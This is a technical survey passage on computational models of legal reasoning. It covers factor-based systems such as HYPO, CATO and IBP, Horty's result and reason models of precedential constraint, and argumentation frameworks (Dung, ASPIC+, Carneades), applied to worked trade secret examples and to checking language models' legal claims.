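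Coding also involves judgment. A second coder might reason that someone who signs a nondisclosure agreement must know that the information is confidential, and add F21 to the new dispute, which would remove the defendant's first distinction. A missing factor is ambiguous, since the fact may be false or nobody may have mentioned it. HYPO stored "unknown" and "false" as different values, but a list that marks each factor only as present or absent can't record that difference.

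HYPO depended on people for much of what makes a citation warranted. Its criteria excluded overruled cases, but someone had to record that a court had overruled them. Its cases came from different states and ranged from 1845 to 1980, but it ignored the court and the date when ranking them. An argument could therefore describe a precedent's facts accurately even though the precedent was not binding in the state where the dispute arose.

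### From arguing to predicting

Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus adapted CATO to predict who would win. Their program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), divides a trade secret claim into five issues. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable and that the plaintiff kept it secret. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant either used improper means, or used the information and broke a confidential relationship by doing so. IBP decides which side the factors favour on each issue and then combines the results.

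IBP also gives some factors more influence than others. "Knockout" factors describe conduct that the law clearly forbids or encourages, and they greatly raise one side's chance of winning. Weak factors raise it only a little, and IBP ignores an issue if only weak factors bear on it.

Ashley and Brüninghaus used 184 coded cases to test IBP and versions of HYPO and CATO adapted to make predictions. The last column excludes cases in which a program made no prediction.

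| Program | Correct, all 184 cases | No prediction | Correct when it made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.8% | 1 case | about 92% |
| CATO version | 77% | 22 cases | about 88% |
| HYPO version | 67.9% | 50 cases | 93.3% |

A program that learned its own rules from the cases scored 88% overall. HYPO had the lowest overall score because it made no prediction in more than a quarter of the cases, but its predictions were right about as often as IBP's. For a lawyer who wants arguments based on precedent, a program that makes no prediction when its cases don't settle the matter may be more useful than its overall score suggests.

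These figures probably overstate how well the programs would do on a live dispute. The coders worked from judicial opinions, and a judge who has already reached a decision may describe the facts in a way that supports it. The two sides in a live dispute would also disagree about which factors were present.

Other researchers wanted programs to represent why a factor matters. In 1993, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued that courts choose between competing factors in light of the purposes of the law. Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor turned this idea into a method that links each factor to a social value, such as respect for confidentiality agreements, and uses past decisions to infer which values courts prefer. These preferences can suggest a result for a combination of factors that no court has faced. A program called AGATHA automated the method and did about as well as IBP, though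 on a smaller set of cases.

VJAP, a later system built by Grabmair (2016), also ties its predictions to arguments. For each case, it builds a graph of the arguments, weighs how the facts affect the values behind trade secret law, and compares the balance with the trade-offs in earlier decisions. *Predicting Trade Secret Case Outcomes Using Argument Schemes* (2017) explains that the system calculates its confidence using numerical weights learned from past cases, then writes out a legal argument for its prediction. Readers can look up the precedents it cites, but they can't check the weights in the same way because no court has stated them.

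### Why the systems stayed small

HYPO's files held 30 actual and hypothetical cases in 1988, CATO's held 148, and the IBP test used 184. For each new case, someone with legal training had to read the opinion and decide which factors it contained. Ashley and Rissland listed the cost of building and maintaining such an index among the main drawbacks of their approach in 1987. Santosh and colleagues still describe the need for expensive legal expertise as the field's bottleneck. Most of the coded trade secret cases never became available to outsiders, so researchers couldn't easily build on each other's work.

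A few hundred cases cover only a small part of even one area of law. With 13 factors on each side, there are 8,192 combinations per side and about 67 million ways to pair them. Most pairings will never have a precedent of their own, but one decision can settle many related pairings. The next problem is to work out which ones.

A factor list is also of little use outside its own field. For their later systems, Rissland and her students had to analyse new areas of law: home-office tax deductions for CABARET and personal bankruptcy for BankXX. Their system SPIRE used a small set of coded cases to generate searches of a much larger collection. People then had to analyse fewer cases in detail, though someone still had to code the first set.

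Even within trade secrets law, researchers had to add to the list. HYPO's dimensions barely covered how the defendant had obtained the information, and CATO's larger collection of cases included more disputes about this.

Courts also change the list of factors. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let police search a car without a warrant, partly because the car could be driven away before they got one. The opinion didn't discuss the driver's privacy, which the Court stressed in *South Dakota v. Opperman* (1976). In *California v. Carney* (1985), the Court had to consider how to tell a vehicle from a home. A database that began with *Carroll* would have needed new factors each time. Coders would also have had to decide whether to add the new factors to older cases, whose judges had never considered them.

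### Do factors flatten judicial reasoning?

Critics object that a list of factors leaves out much of what persuades a judge. Factor F16, for example, applies whether a competitor could learn a secret by glancing at the product or only after years of expert work. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *ANGELIC Secrets*, point out that earlier systems in this area also gave every factor the same force.

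The list also leaves out how the facts relate to each other. The new dispute above includes a nondisclosure agreement and a disclosure during negotiations. If the defendant signed the agreement first and it covered the negotiations, the disclosure hardly hurts the plaintiff. If the defendant signed it a year later, the disclosure could be decisive. F4 and F1 are present either way, so the program would produce the same three plies.

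Santosh and colleagues recall Berman and Hafner's point that a defendant may win an early case for a procedural reason, such as a lack of evidence. That win gives little support to a later defendant with similar facts if a court decides the later case on its merits. Berman and Hafner also observed that a strong precedent can weaken over time, until a skilled lawyer would no longer expect courts to follow it.

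Ashley accepted that HYPO simplified legal reasoning and that judges also rely on principles, but he argued that principles don't remove the need to compare cases. The two sides will usually disagree about what a principle means and whether it applies, and each will cite earlier cases to support its reading. Those cases then need comparing too. To keep this from continuing indefinitely, HYPO starts with descriptions of fact that lawyers would accept without citing another case.

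This is a good defence of HYPO as a tool for finding arguments. A lawyer can add the missing context, and CATO's students could practise distinguishing cases without it. The defence is weaker for programs that predict outcomes, because a case's outcome also depends on context the factors leave out.

Researchers have responded by restoring some of the detail. Al-Abdulkarim and her co-authors replaced yes-or-no factors with positions on seven scales, which improved their program's predictions, particularly in cases involving F16. It predicted 96.8% of the available cases correctly, but only after they corrected the coding of two cases, as they had proposed in an earlier paper. The program still could not argue about where a case belonged on a scale. A person decided that before the program started, even though it may be the point the two sides dispute.

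## When does a past decision force the result in a new case?

A past decision forces the result in a new case if no difference between the two cases could justify the opposite result. Researchers call this precedential constraint. The philosopher John Horty defined two models of it, which use different tests for which differences count. Unlike HYPO and CATO, which show what each side could argue, Horty's models show when one side has to win. His models describe cases by factors, so a program can apply them to records like CATO's.

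The invented trade secret cases illustrate how the models work. The plaintiff won Case A with F4 (nondisclosure agreement) and F21 (defendant knew the information was confidential) against F16 (reverse-engineerable). The defendant won Case B with F1 (disclosure in negotiations) and F16 against F6 (security measures). The undecided dispute has F4 and F6 for the plaintiff and F1 and F16 for the defendant. A simpler dispute, with only F4 and F16, shows where the models differ.

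### The result model

The result model uses only the facts of a precedent and which side won, not the court's explanation. A precedent binds if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it contains every factor that favoured that side and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning.

In the simpler dispute, Case A does not bind the court, because the dispute lacks F21. Case B does not bind it either, because the dispute lacks F1 and includes F4, a plaintiff's factor absent from Case B. The court can therefore decide for either side. If the dispute also included F21, Case A would force a decision for the plaintiff.

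### The reason model

Horty published the reason model in 2011, building on a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. It adds one entry to each record, the factors that the court gave as the reason for its decision. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out the definitions.

When a court decides for one side, it ranks its reason above every opposing reason present in the case. If the court in Case A relied on F4 alone, it ranked F4, with or without further plaintiff's factors, above F16. A set of precedents is inconsistent if it ranks each of two reasons above the other. A court may decide a new case for either side, for any reason present in the facts, as long as adding its decision keeps the set consistent. A result is forced if every possible reason for the opposite result would create an inconsistency.

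In the simpler dispute, the defendant's only factor is F16. A decision for the defendant would require ranking F16 above F4, which contradicts Case A, so the plaintiff must win. The missing F21 makes no difference, because the court in Case A did not rely on it.

For a consistent set of precedents, each model reduces to two conditions. Let W be the factors that favoured the precedent's winner, L those that favoured its loser, and R the part of W that the court relied on. Let W′ and L′ be the factors in the new case that favour the winner's side and the loser's side, respectively. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

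| Model | The precedent forces the same result if |
|---|---|
| Result model | W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L |
| Reason model | R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L |

If the court relied on every factor in the winner's favour, R equals W and the two models give the same result. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special kind of reason model. In both models a single precedent can force a result, so a program can identify that precedent for a reader to look up.

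Neither model forces a result in the fuller dispute. Under the result model, Case A does not bind because F21 is missing and F1 is new, and Case B does not bind because F4 is new. The reason model does limit which reasons can justify a decision for either side.

| Winner | Reason | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | F4 | Yes | No precedent ranks F1 or F16 above F4 |
| Plaintiff | F6 | No | The plaintiff in Case B had F6 and lost to F1 and F16 |
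| Defendant | F1 | Yes | Case A did not involve F1 |
| Defendant | F16 | No | The court in Case A ranked F4 above F16 |

A plaintiff whose brief relies on the security measures alone is therefore asking the court to contradict Case B, though the plaintiff could still win on other grounds.

Under either model, one precedent decides only a small fraction of the possible cases. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations. Under the result model, a new case governed by Case A must include F4 and F21. It may also include F16 and any of the other 11 plaintiff's factors, but no others. That makes 2 × 2¹¹ = 4,096 combinations, or one in 16,384. Under the reason model, F21 is optional, which doubles the total to 8,192.

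*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) also argues that lawyers can too easily find a distinguishing factor, and it proposes applying precedents to one issue at a time. In its tree of issues, no question depends directly on more than five others, so at most 32 cases would settle each question. Fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree, even under the result model. But those precedents would have to contain the right combinations of factors, and courts decide only the disputes that people bring to them.

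### Distinguishing as a change to the earlier rule

Lawyers often describe a precedent as a rule. If the court in Case A relied on F4, the rule from Case A is that the plaintiff wins when the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) mentions a strict model in which a precedent applies whenever its reason does. In that model, Case A would decide the fuller dispute for the plaintiff, but Case B would decide it for the defendant if the court there relied on F1.

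Courts can avoid such clashes by distinguishing the earlier case, which means adding a condition to its rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes two formal limits on this. The later court must keep the earlier rule's conditions and can only add to them. The narrower rule must still support the result in the earlier case.

A court could therefore change the rule in Case A to "the plaintiff wins if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, unless the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations". Case A involved no such disclosure, so its plaintiff would still win. The court could not add "unless others could reverse-engineer the information", because the plaintiff in Case A would then lose.

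These answers match the table's. Horty proved that, in general, courts can reach the same decisions by changing rules within these limits as by keeping a ranking of reasons consistent. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he argues that courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons rather than as making and changing rules.

Distinguishing a case adds to that ranking. If the court decides the fuller dispute for the defendant because of F1, it ranks F1 above F4 and F6 combined. A court would then have to decide for the defendant in a later case with only F4 and F1.

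### Adding degrees

Factors do not record how strong a fact is, so Horty extended both models to dimensions like those in HYPO. In his first version, the reason model was equivalent to the result model.

Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent had told ten outsiders its secret and had security measures at level six of eight. The court ruled for the plaintiff because the measures were at least at level four. In a new dispute, the measures are at level five and everything else is the same. The later court can distinguish the precedent even though the first court's reason still applies, because "security no better than level five" is a reason for the defendant that did not hold in the precedent. A slightly weaker position on any dimension supplies such a reason, so the precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the plaintiff on every dimension, as in the result model.

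Adam Rigoni's *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent* offers a different version that keeps the models distinct. It concludes that dimensions matter because they make it possible to compare reasons that favor the same side.

In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that the models don't need dimensions, because dimensions can be used earlier, to decide which factors apply. In the example, a court would first decide whether level-five measures are good enough to count as F6, and the precedents would then constrain the court through factors alone. This keeps the check against precedent simple, but a person still has to settle any dispute about the measures first, as with the scales that Al-Abdulkarim and her co-authors used.

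### Conflicting and overruled precedents

Both of Horty's models assume that the existing precedents are consistent, which real ones may not be. Di Florio and colleagues give an example with two trade secret cases:

| | Earlier case 1 | Earlier case 2 | New dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures (plaintiff) | yes | yes | yes |
| Deception by the defendant (plaintiff) | – | yes | yes |
| Reverse-engineerable product (defendant) | yes | yes | yes |
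| Disclosure to outsiders (defendant) | yes | – | yes |
| Winner | plaintiff | defendant | undecided |

The plaintiff in case 2 had the stronger facts but lost. The new dispute is at least as strong for the plaintiff as case 1, and at least as strong for the defendant as case 2. The result model therefore forces both outcomes.

Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by adding the court and the date to each record. Their main example follows the civil courts of England and Wales. A decision binds only if it is earlier and its court has authority over the court hearing the new dispute, so a County Court decision would not bind the High Court. Decisions from the same day or week can count as simultaneous, since the second court might not have been able to read the first court's reasons. *When Precedents Clash* (2024), which presents an earlier version of this approach, shows that the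 result model can be used to determine which cases are relevant.

In the model, a court with the power to overrule a relevant precedent does so by deciding against it. The UK Supreme Court is not formally bound by its own past decisions, so if it had decided both cases in the table, the later one would have overruled the earlier. Where a conflict remains, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails.

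In the reason model, overruling a precedent removes it and the rankings it supplied. If a court overruled Case A, F4 would no longer rank above F16, and a court could again decide the simpler dispute for either side.

This work supplies information that HYPO ignored when it ranked precedents. Di Florio and colleagues describe it as theoretical, though someone could build a checking program on its logic. The logic assigns binding force to whole courts, so to handle *Lee*, the unpublished decision on appeal deadlines, a program would need a further entry marking that opinion as not binding even though its court's published opinions are.

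### Checking a claim that precedent requires a result

With these definitions, a program can test a language model's claim that precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff. It labels the claim true if the plaintiff must win, false if the defendant must win, and open if the court could decide either way. The table applies this test to the file containing Cases A and B, again assuming that the court in Case A relied on F4 alone.

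| Factors in the new dispute | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| F4, F21, F16, and F8 (access saved the defendant time or money) | true | true |
| F4, F16 | open | true |
| F4, F6, F16, F1 | open | open |
| F6, F16, F1, and F10 (disclosure to outsiders) | false | false |

With an "open" label, the argument may still be good, but "requires" overstates the precedent's force, so the writer should claim only that the precedent supports the plaintiff. Checking the cited case's facts would miss this overstatement, because the facts could all be correct.

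The program calculates the label from the records without using a language model, so it cannot repeat a drafting model's mistake in reasoning. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, use this approach to test whether language models can find the distinctions between two cases. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and used a conventional program to compute the correct answers, following CATO's definition of a distinction. A language model's answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right factors. The result model's test is closely related, since a precedent forces its result exactly when the list of distinctions is empty.

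The same test can apply to software that predicts winners without giving an argument. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* expresses both of Horty's models as classifiers, which take a set of factors and return an outcome. A tester could give such software the factors F4 and F16 and check whether its prediction contradicts Case A.

All these labels depend on how the cases are coded. If a coder decided that the court in Case A relied on F4 and F21 together, the reason model's label for the simpler dispute would change from true to open.

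### Do courts reason this way?

Courts rarely label their holdings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even an explicit formulation does not bind later courts word for word. Its example is a manufacturer held liable to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The holding could cover beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can cause injury if made carelessly, and each reading would bind courts in a different set of later cases.

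Courts also narrow the reasons given in earlier decisions. Mullins's example is the doctrine of common employment, under which an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. Similarly, a court that wanted to rule for the defendant in the simpler trade secret dispute could say that Case A depended on both F4 and F21.

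Horty regards this as a form of overruling, because it removes a ranking that the earlier court established, whereas ordinary distinguishing only adds rankings. Mullins agrees but considers it a limited form, since the later court must still accept the earlier case's facts and result. If courts could do this freely, they could narrow every precedent until its reason included all the factors in the winner's favour. The reason model would then constrain courts no more than the result model does. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn had already described the extreme form of the practice, in which a court confines a case "to its particular facts".

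One reply is to treat the missing fact as a new factor. The court would distinguish Case A in the ordinary way, on the ground that the defendant did not know the information was confidential. Mullins doubts that this always works, because the record may contain nothing about what the defendant knew, and the absence of a factor for one side does not always help the other.

Mullins defends the reason model by arguing that courts have less freedom to narrow precedents than the objection assumes. Only courts that can overrule precedents may be able to narrow them, and repeated use of a reason makes it harder to narrow. Suppose that in another case F4 and F6 favoured the plaintiff, F16 favoured the defendant, and the court again relied on F4 alone. A later court could not explain both decisions by the combination of F4 and F21, because F21 was absent from the second case. It could give each case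 a different narrow reason, but that would look unprincipled. Mullins is inclined to treat this as a matter of coherence rather than a strict prohibition, so the risk of collapse remains.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) acknowledge that courts may not follow the formal constraint in practice. The formal models are therefore better suited to checking whether a decision would be consistent with coded precedents than to predicting what a judge will do.

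A program that checks legal arguments should report whether a result is forced under the result model or only under the reason model. Mullins proves that a result forced under the result model remains forced however later courts narrow the reasons in the precedents. A result forced only under the reason model depends on how someone has read the court's opinion, so the program should also point to the passage where the court gave its reason.

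## How does an argumentation framework decide which arguments stand?

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. In the simplest case, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it falls, and it falls if any argument that attacks it stands. A program can apply this rule to a whole exchange between two parties, even when precedent would allow a decision for either side.

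The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard version in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which starts from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." In its opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about which government is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins under the framework, whether or not the accusation is true.

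### Which arguments can someone accept together?

Dung's definitions pick out sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together, called extensions.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Conflict-free set | No argument in the set attacks itself or another member |
| Argument acceptable relative to a set | For every argument that attacks it, some member of the set attacks the attacker |
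| Admissible set | A conflict-free set in which every member is acceptable relative to the set |
| Preferred extension | An admissible set that no larger admissible set contains |
| Stable extension | A conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it |
| Grounded extension | The smallest set that contains exactly the arguments acceptable relative to it |

A framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is the set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable relative to S.

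The three kinds of extension can differ when arguments attack each other in a circle. For example, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests that he was. These two arguments attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument, and both are stable. The grounded extension is empty, because accepting either argument requires first assuming that the other is rejected. Some frameworks have no stable extension, such as one whose only argument attacks itself.

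Dung proved that if a framework has no endless chain of attacks, it has exactly one extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable. A finite framework meets this condition when its attacks form no cycles. For checking legal arguments, the grounded extension is the cautious choice because it excludes both sides of an unresolved conflict.

### Finding the grounded extension

In a finite framework, a program can find the grounded extension in four steps:

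1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Any arguments left over are undecided, like the two about Nixon.

The trade secret dispute from the earlier sections is a small example. The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and the plaintiff took security measures (F6), but the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations (F1) and others could reverse-engineer it (F16). The framework below leaves out the defendant's point that the defendant in Case A knew the information was confidential (F21).

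| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Case A argument | The plaintiff should win, as in Case A, because the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | – |
| Disclosure distinction | The plaintiff here disclosed the information in negotiations, and Case A records no such disclosure | Case A argument |
| Case B counterexample | The defendant won Case B, which also involved disclosure in negotiations | Case A argument |
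| Missing-agreement reply | Case B records no nondisclosure agreement | Case B counterexample |

Suppose the plaintiff then replies that the nondisclosure agreement covered whatever the plaintiff disclosed in the negotiations. This coverage reply attacks the disclosure distinction. The next table shows the procedure without the reply and with it.

| Step | Without the coverage reply | With the coverage reply |
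|---|---|---|
| Accept what nothing attacks | Disclosure distinction, missing-agreement reply | Missing-agreement reply, coverage reply |
| Reject what these attack | Case A argument, Case B counterexample | Disclosure distinction, Case B counterexample |
| Accept what has only rejected attackers | None | Case A argument |

If the plaintiff answers only the counterexample, the Case A argument still falls, because a single unanswered attack is enough to defeat it. The coverage reply defeats the remaining attack, so the argument stands again. Researchers call this reinstatement.

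An argument is accepted if it survives the attacks in the framework. Acceptance is a weaker result than precedential constraint, which requires a court to decide for one side.

### What ASPIC+ adds

Dung's arguments are points in a diagram, so someone has to decide what each one contains and which others it attacks. ASPIC+ is a general method for building the arguments and working out the attacks. It grew out of a European research project from 2004 to 2007, and researchers have since used it to test language models' reasoning.

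*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes an argument as a tree that starts from premises and applies one rule at a time. Premises are either axioms, which nobody can attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack. Rules are either strict or defeasible. If the conditions of a strict rule hold, its conclusion must hold too. For example, if John was in Holland Park and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. The conditions of a defeasible rule only create a presumption that its conclusion holds. Witnesses usually tell the truth, for example, but not if they have a reason to lie.

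The 30-day answer about appealing against the Department of Veterans Affairs can illustrate the three kinds of attack. Its premise is that this is a civil case, its defeasible rule is Rule 4(a)(1)(A), and its conclusion is that the user has 30 days to appeal.

| Attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | "This was a criminal case." |
| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible rule | "Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives you 60 days, so the limit is not 30." |
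| Undercutting | The use of a defeasible rule | "The 30-day rule does not apply when a federal agency is a party." |

A support check would miss the exception. ASPIC+ represents the step from the rule to the user's deadline as an explicit part of the argument, so an exception can attack that step, provided the exception is in the program's files.

Undercutting attacks always succeed. Undermining and rebutting attacks fail if the part they attack is stronger than the attacking argument. In ASPIC+, the user specifies which arguments are stronger, while some other frameworks give arguments numerical strengths.

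The method of comparison can change the result. In an example from Modgil and Prakken, a professor snores in a university library. One argument is that snoring is misbehaviour and the library may deny access to people who misbehave. The other is that the library may not deny access to professors. Suppose the misbehaviour rule outranks the professor rule, but the claim that snoring is misbehaviour is weaker than both. Comparing only the last rule in each argument keeps the professor out, while comparing the arguments' weakest parts lets the professor stay. Some researchers argue that the last-rule method is right for law because only the two access rules conflict.

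Preferences can also represent precedents. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a precedent as two opposing defeasible rules, one for each side, plus a third rule that ranks them. If the court in Case A relied on F4 alone, the case supplies the rules "F4, so the plaintiff wins" and "F16, so the defendant wins", and ranks the plaintiff's rule higher. In a new dispute with only those two factors, the defendant's rebuttal fails and the plaintiff's argument stands. Horty's reason model gives the same result.

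### CATO's moves as ASPIC+ rules

*A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (Prakken, Wyner and colleagues, 2013) turns CATO's argument moves into argument schemes, or templates, and expresses each as a defeasible rule. A program can then find the attacks from the factor lists, so nobody has to draw them by hand. The table applies the plaintiff's schemes and the attacks on them to Case A.

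| Scheme | Condition | In the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | The shared plaintiff's factors outrank the shared defendant's factors | F4 outranks F16, so the plaintiff should win |
| Ranking | The plaintiff won the precedent | Case A supplies the ranking |
| Distinction: new weakness | The new dispute has an extra defendant's factor | F1 undercuts the main argument |
| Distinction: missing strength | The precedent had an extra plaintiff's factor | F21 undercuts the ranking |
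| Cancellation | Opposing factors in the new dispute fall under the same abstract factor | F4 cancels F1 |
| Substitution | Factors for the same side fall under the same abstract factor | F4 in the new dispute substitutes for F21 in Case A |
| Counterexample | The defendant won a case containing all the factors in the ranking | Not available, because Case B lacks F4 |

The plaintiff's main argument survives both distinctions. The missing-agreement reply is unnecessary, because the definition of a counterexample already excludes Case B.

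But the defendant can use the same schemes to build an argument from Case B, in which F1 and F16 outranked F6. The plaintiff would distinguish Case B by pointing to the nondisclosure agreement. F4 and F6 fall under the same abstract factor in the hierarchy, so the defendant can answer that the security measures in Case B gave that plaintiff similar support. The defendant's argument therefore survives too. The two main arguments rebut each other, and Prakken and colleagues treat such arguments as equally strong. This gives two preferred extensions, one for each side, and a grounded extension that contains neither main argument.

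The plaintiff had the last word in the small framework only because it left out the defendant's answer about the security measures. The stand-off is also consistent with the result and reason models, under which the court could decide this dispute for either side.

The cancellation scheme is cruder than the plaintiff's coverage reply because it applies whenever F4 and F1 are both present, whether or not the agreement covered the disclosure. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) adds schemes for deciding which factors the facts support. These come before the schemes that resolve the issues and the outcome.

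Prakken and colleagues tested their schemes by hand on a real dispute. Tony Mason, a bartender, invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade and described it to a sales representative for the Jack Daniel's distillery, which later built a national promotion around it. The precedent was *Bryce v. Gladstone*, which a software company had won after disclosing its product in negotiations. Most of the distinctions between the cases could be answered. For instance, others could have worked out Mason's recipe, but his drink was unique, and these two factors cancel each other. The exception was that the coders had recorded identical products on the two sides in *Bryce* but not in Mason's case.

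The argument from *Bryce* therefore failed, although the real jury found for Mason and awarded him one dollar. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the drinks may have been identical too, but so obviously that nobody mentioned it. If so, the argument failed because a factor list was missing one entry.

Under these schemes, a judge who prefers the plaintiff's argument can't use that preference to dismiss a distinction, because distinctions are undercutting attacks. The plaintiff has to answer with a cancellation or a substitution. Preferences matter again if the parties dispute whether the cancelling or substituted factor is strong enough.

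### Critical questions and the burden of proof

Many argument schemes come with critical questions, which cover the usual ways to challenge that kind of argument. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, give the example of the argument from expert opinion, in which a claim is plausible if an expert asserts it and it falls within the expert's field. Its six critical questions are how credible the expert is, whether the claim belongs to the expert's field, whether the testimony implies the claim, whether the expert is reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether evidence supports the claim.

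Sometimes asking a question is enough to make the other side respond, and sometimes the person asking has to bring evidence. Carneades, a model and a program, represents this difference with three kinds of premise. The person making an argument must always support its ordinary premises. Assumptions hold until someone questions them. Exceptions count against the argument only if there is evidence for them.

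This choice affects arguments that cite cases, such as "Case C held that the agreement covers the disclosure, so it does." If the existence of Case C is an assumption, an invented case passes until someone questions it. If its existence is an ordinary premise, the argument fails until someone finds the case. In court, a program could treat a later overruling as an exception and leave the opponent to find it. A person using a chatbot alone has no opponent, so a program that advises such users should treat "Case C is still good law" as an ordinary premise too.

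Carneades also assigns a proof standard to each issue, such as "more likely than not" in a civil case or "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal one. It separates the burden of production (the duty to bring some evidence) from the burden of persuasion (the risk of losing the issue if the evidence does not convince). The two burdens can fall on different parties and change during the proceedings. Under Dutch civil law, for example, someone who claims that a contract exists must first bring evidence for the claims of offer and acceptance. If the other party then stays silent, the court must accept both claims.

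### What does the calculation guarantee?

A given list of arguments and attacks has exactly one grounded extension, so anyone who repeats the procedure will get the same result. No two arguments in the extension attack each other, and it contains a reply to every attack on its members.

In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, Modgil and Prakken (2018) show that, under certain assumptions, the conclusions in an ASPIC+ extension do not contradict each other and include everything that follows from them by strict rules. Prakken and colleagues proved that their case-based schemes satisfy these assumptions.

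An argumentation framework evaluates arguments only by the attacks between them, not by their content, so an argument can stand even if its premises are false. Sartor's *Argumentation in AI and law* distinguishes the validity of an inference, which concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, from its soundness, which also requires acceptable premises.

Suppose the plaintiff's coverage reply relies on Case C, which a language model invented. According to the invented decision, a nondisclosure agreement also protects information the plaintiff disclosed before the defendant signed. The framework has the same five arguments and the same attacks as before, so the result cannot change.

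| Framework | Accepted arguments | Case A argument |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage reply | Disclosure distinction, missing-agreement reply | Falls |
| Coverage reply based on a real case | Case A argument, missing-agreement reply, coverage reply | Stands |
| Coverage reply based on an invented case | Case A argument, missing-agreement reply, coverage reply | Stands |
| The invented case, plus the objection "Case C does not exist" | Objection, disclosure distinction, missing-agreement reply | Falls |

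A person or another program has to search for Case C and add the objection, which the framework then handles correctly. In ASPIC+, the objection is possible only if the existence of Case C is an ordinary premise, because nobody can attack an axiom. The schemes of Prakken and colleagues assume that the case records are correct and treat them as axioms, so if someone had entered Case C in those records, the program could not have represented the objection.

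The framework also can't detect a missing argument. The procedure worked as designed when the plaintiff won, but nobody had entered the defendant's answer about the security measures.

### Giving each premise a source and a status

One remedy is to record where each premise comes from and whether anyone has checked it. Sartor gives schemes that do part of this. Under one, a rule holds if a legislative authority has enacted it. An argument that relies on a 30-day limit then starts with the claim that a particular authority enacted that limit, which a reader can look up, instead of just asserting the limit. In *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues similarly let a factor be either an entry in the program's files or the conclusion of another scheme.

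Carneades records each statement's status as stated, questioned, accepted or rejected. A program for checking legal arguments could record a similar status and a pointer to the source. The table shows how this might look for three premises in the dispute.

| Premise | Source pointer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff won Case A | Final page of the opinion in Case A | Accepted: a reader confirmed it |
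| The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Signature page of the agreement | Accepted: a reader confirmed it |
| The agreement covers earlier disclosures | Case C, page 12 | Rejected: no database contains Case C |

If the program builds arguments only from accepted premises, it cannot build the coverage reply, and the Case A argument falls. A more lenient program could use unchecked premises but mark every conclusion that depends on them.

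To confirm that the Case A argument stands in this framework, a reader would use the pointers to check its premises and those of the two replies that defend it. If a court overruled Case A, someone could change the status of that one premise, and a program could then compute which arguments no longer stand.

An argumentation framework must record a source's legal force separately. Wyner and Bench-Capon, in *Modelling Judicial Context in Argumentation Frameworks*, record which court made each ruling that one argument defeats another. In *Pierson v. Post*, a dispute over a hunted fox, a lower court accepted that hot pursuit was enough for possession, but an appeal court required bodily seizure. Their framework lets the appeal court's ruling override the lower court's, but not the reverse.

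A source pointer can still be wrong. If page 12 of a real case discussed something else, the entry would look just as complete, and only reading the page or running a reliable support check would reveal the error. Someone also has to write the premises, pointers and attacks. Sartor thinks argumentation research has not yet had a major impact on legal practice mainly because such work is costly and its results are often dubious. Like Santosh and colleagues, he suggests that language models could help.

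## Do language models follow an argument scheme when the facts are given to them?

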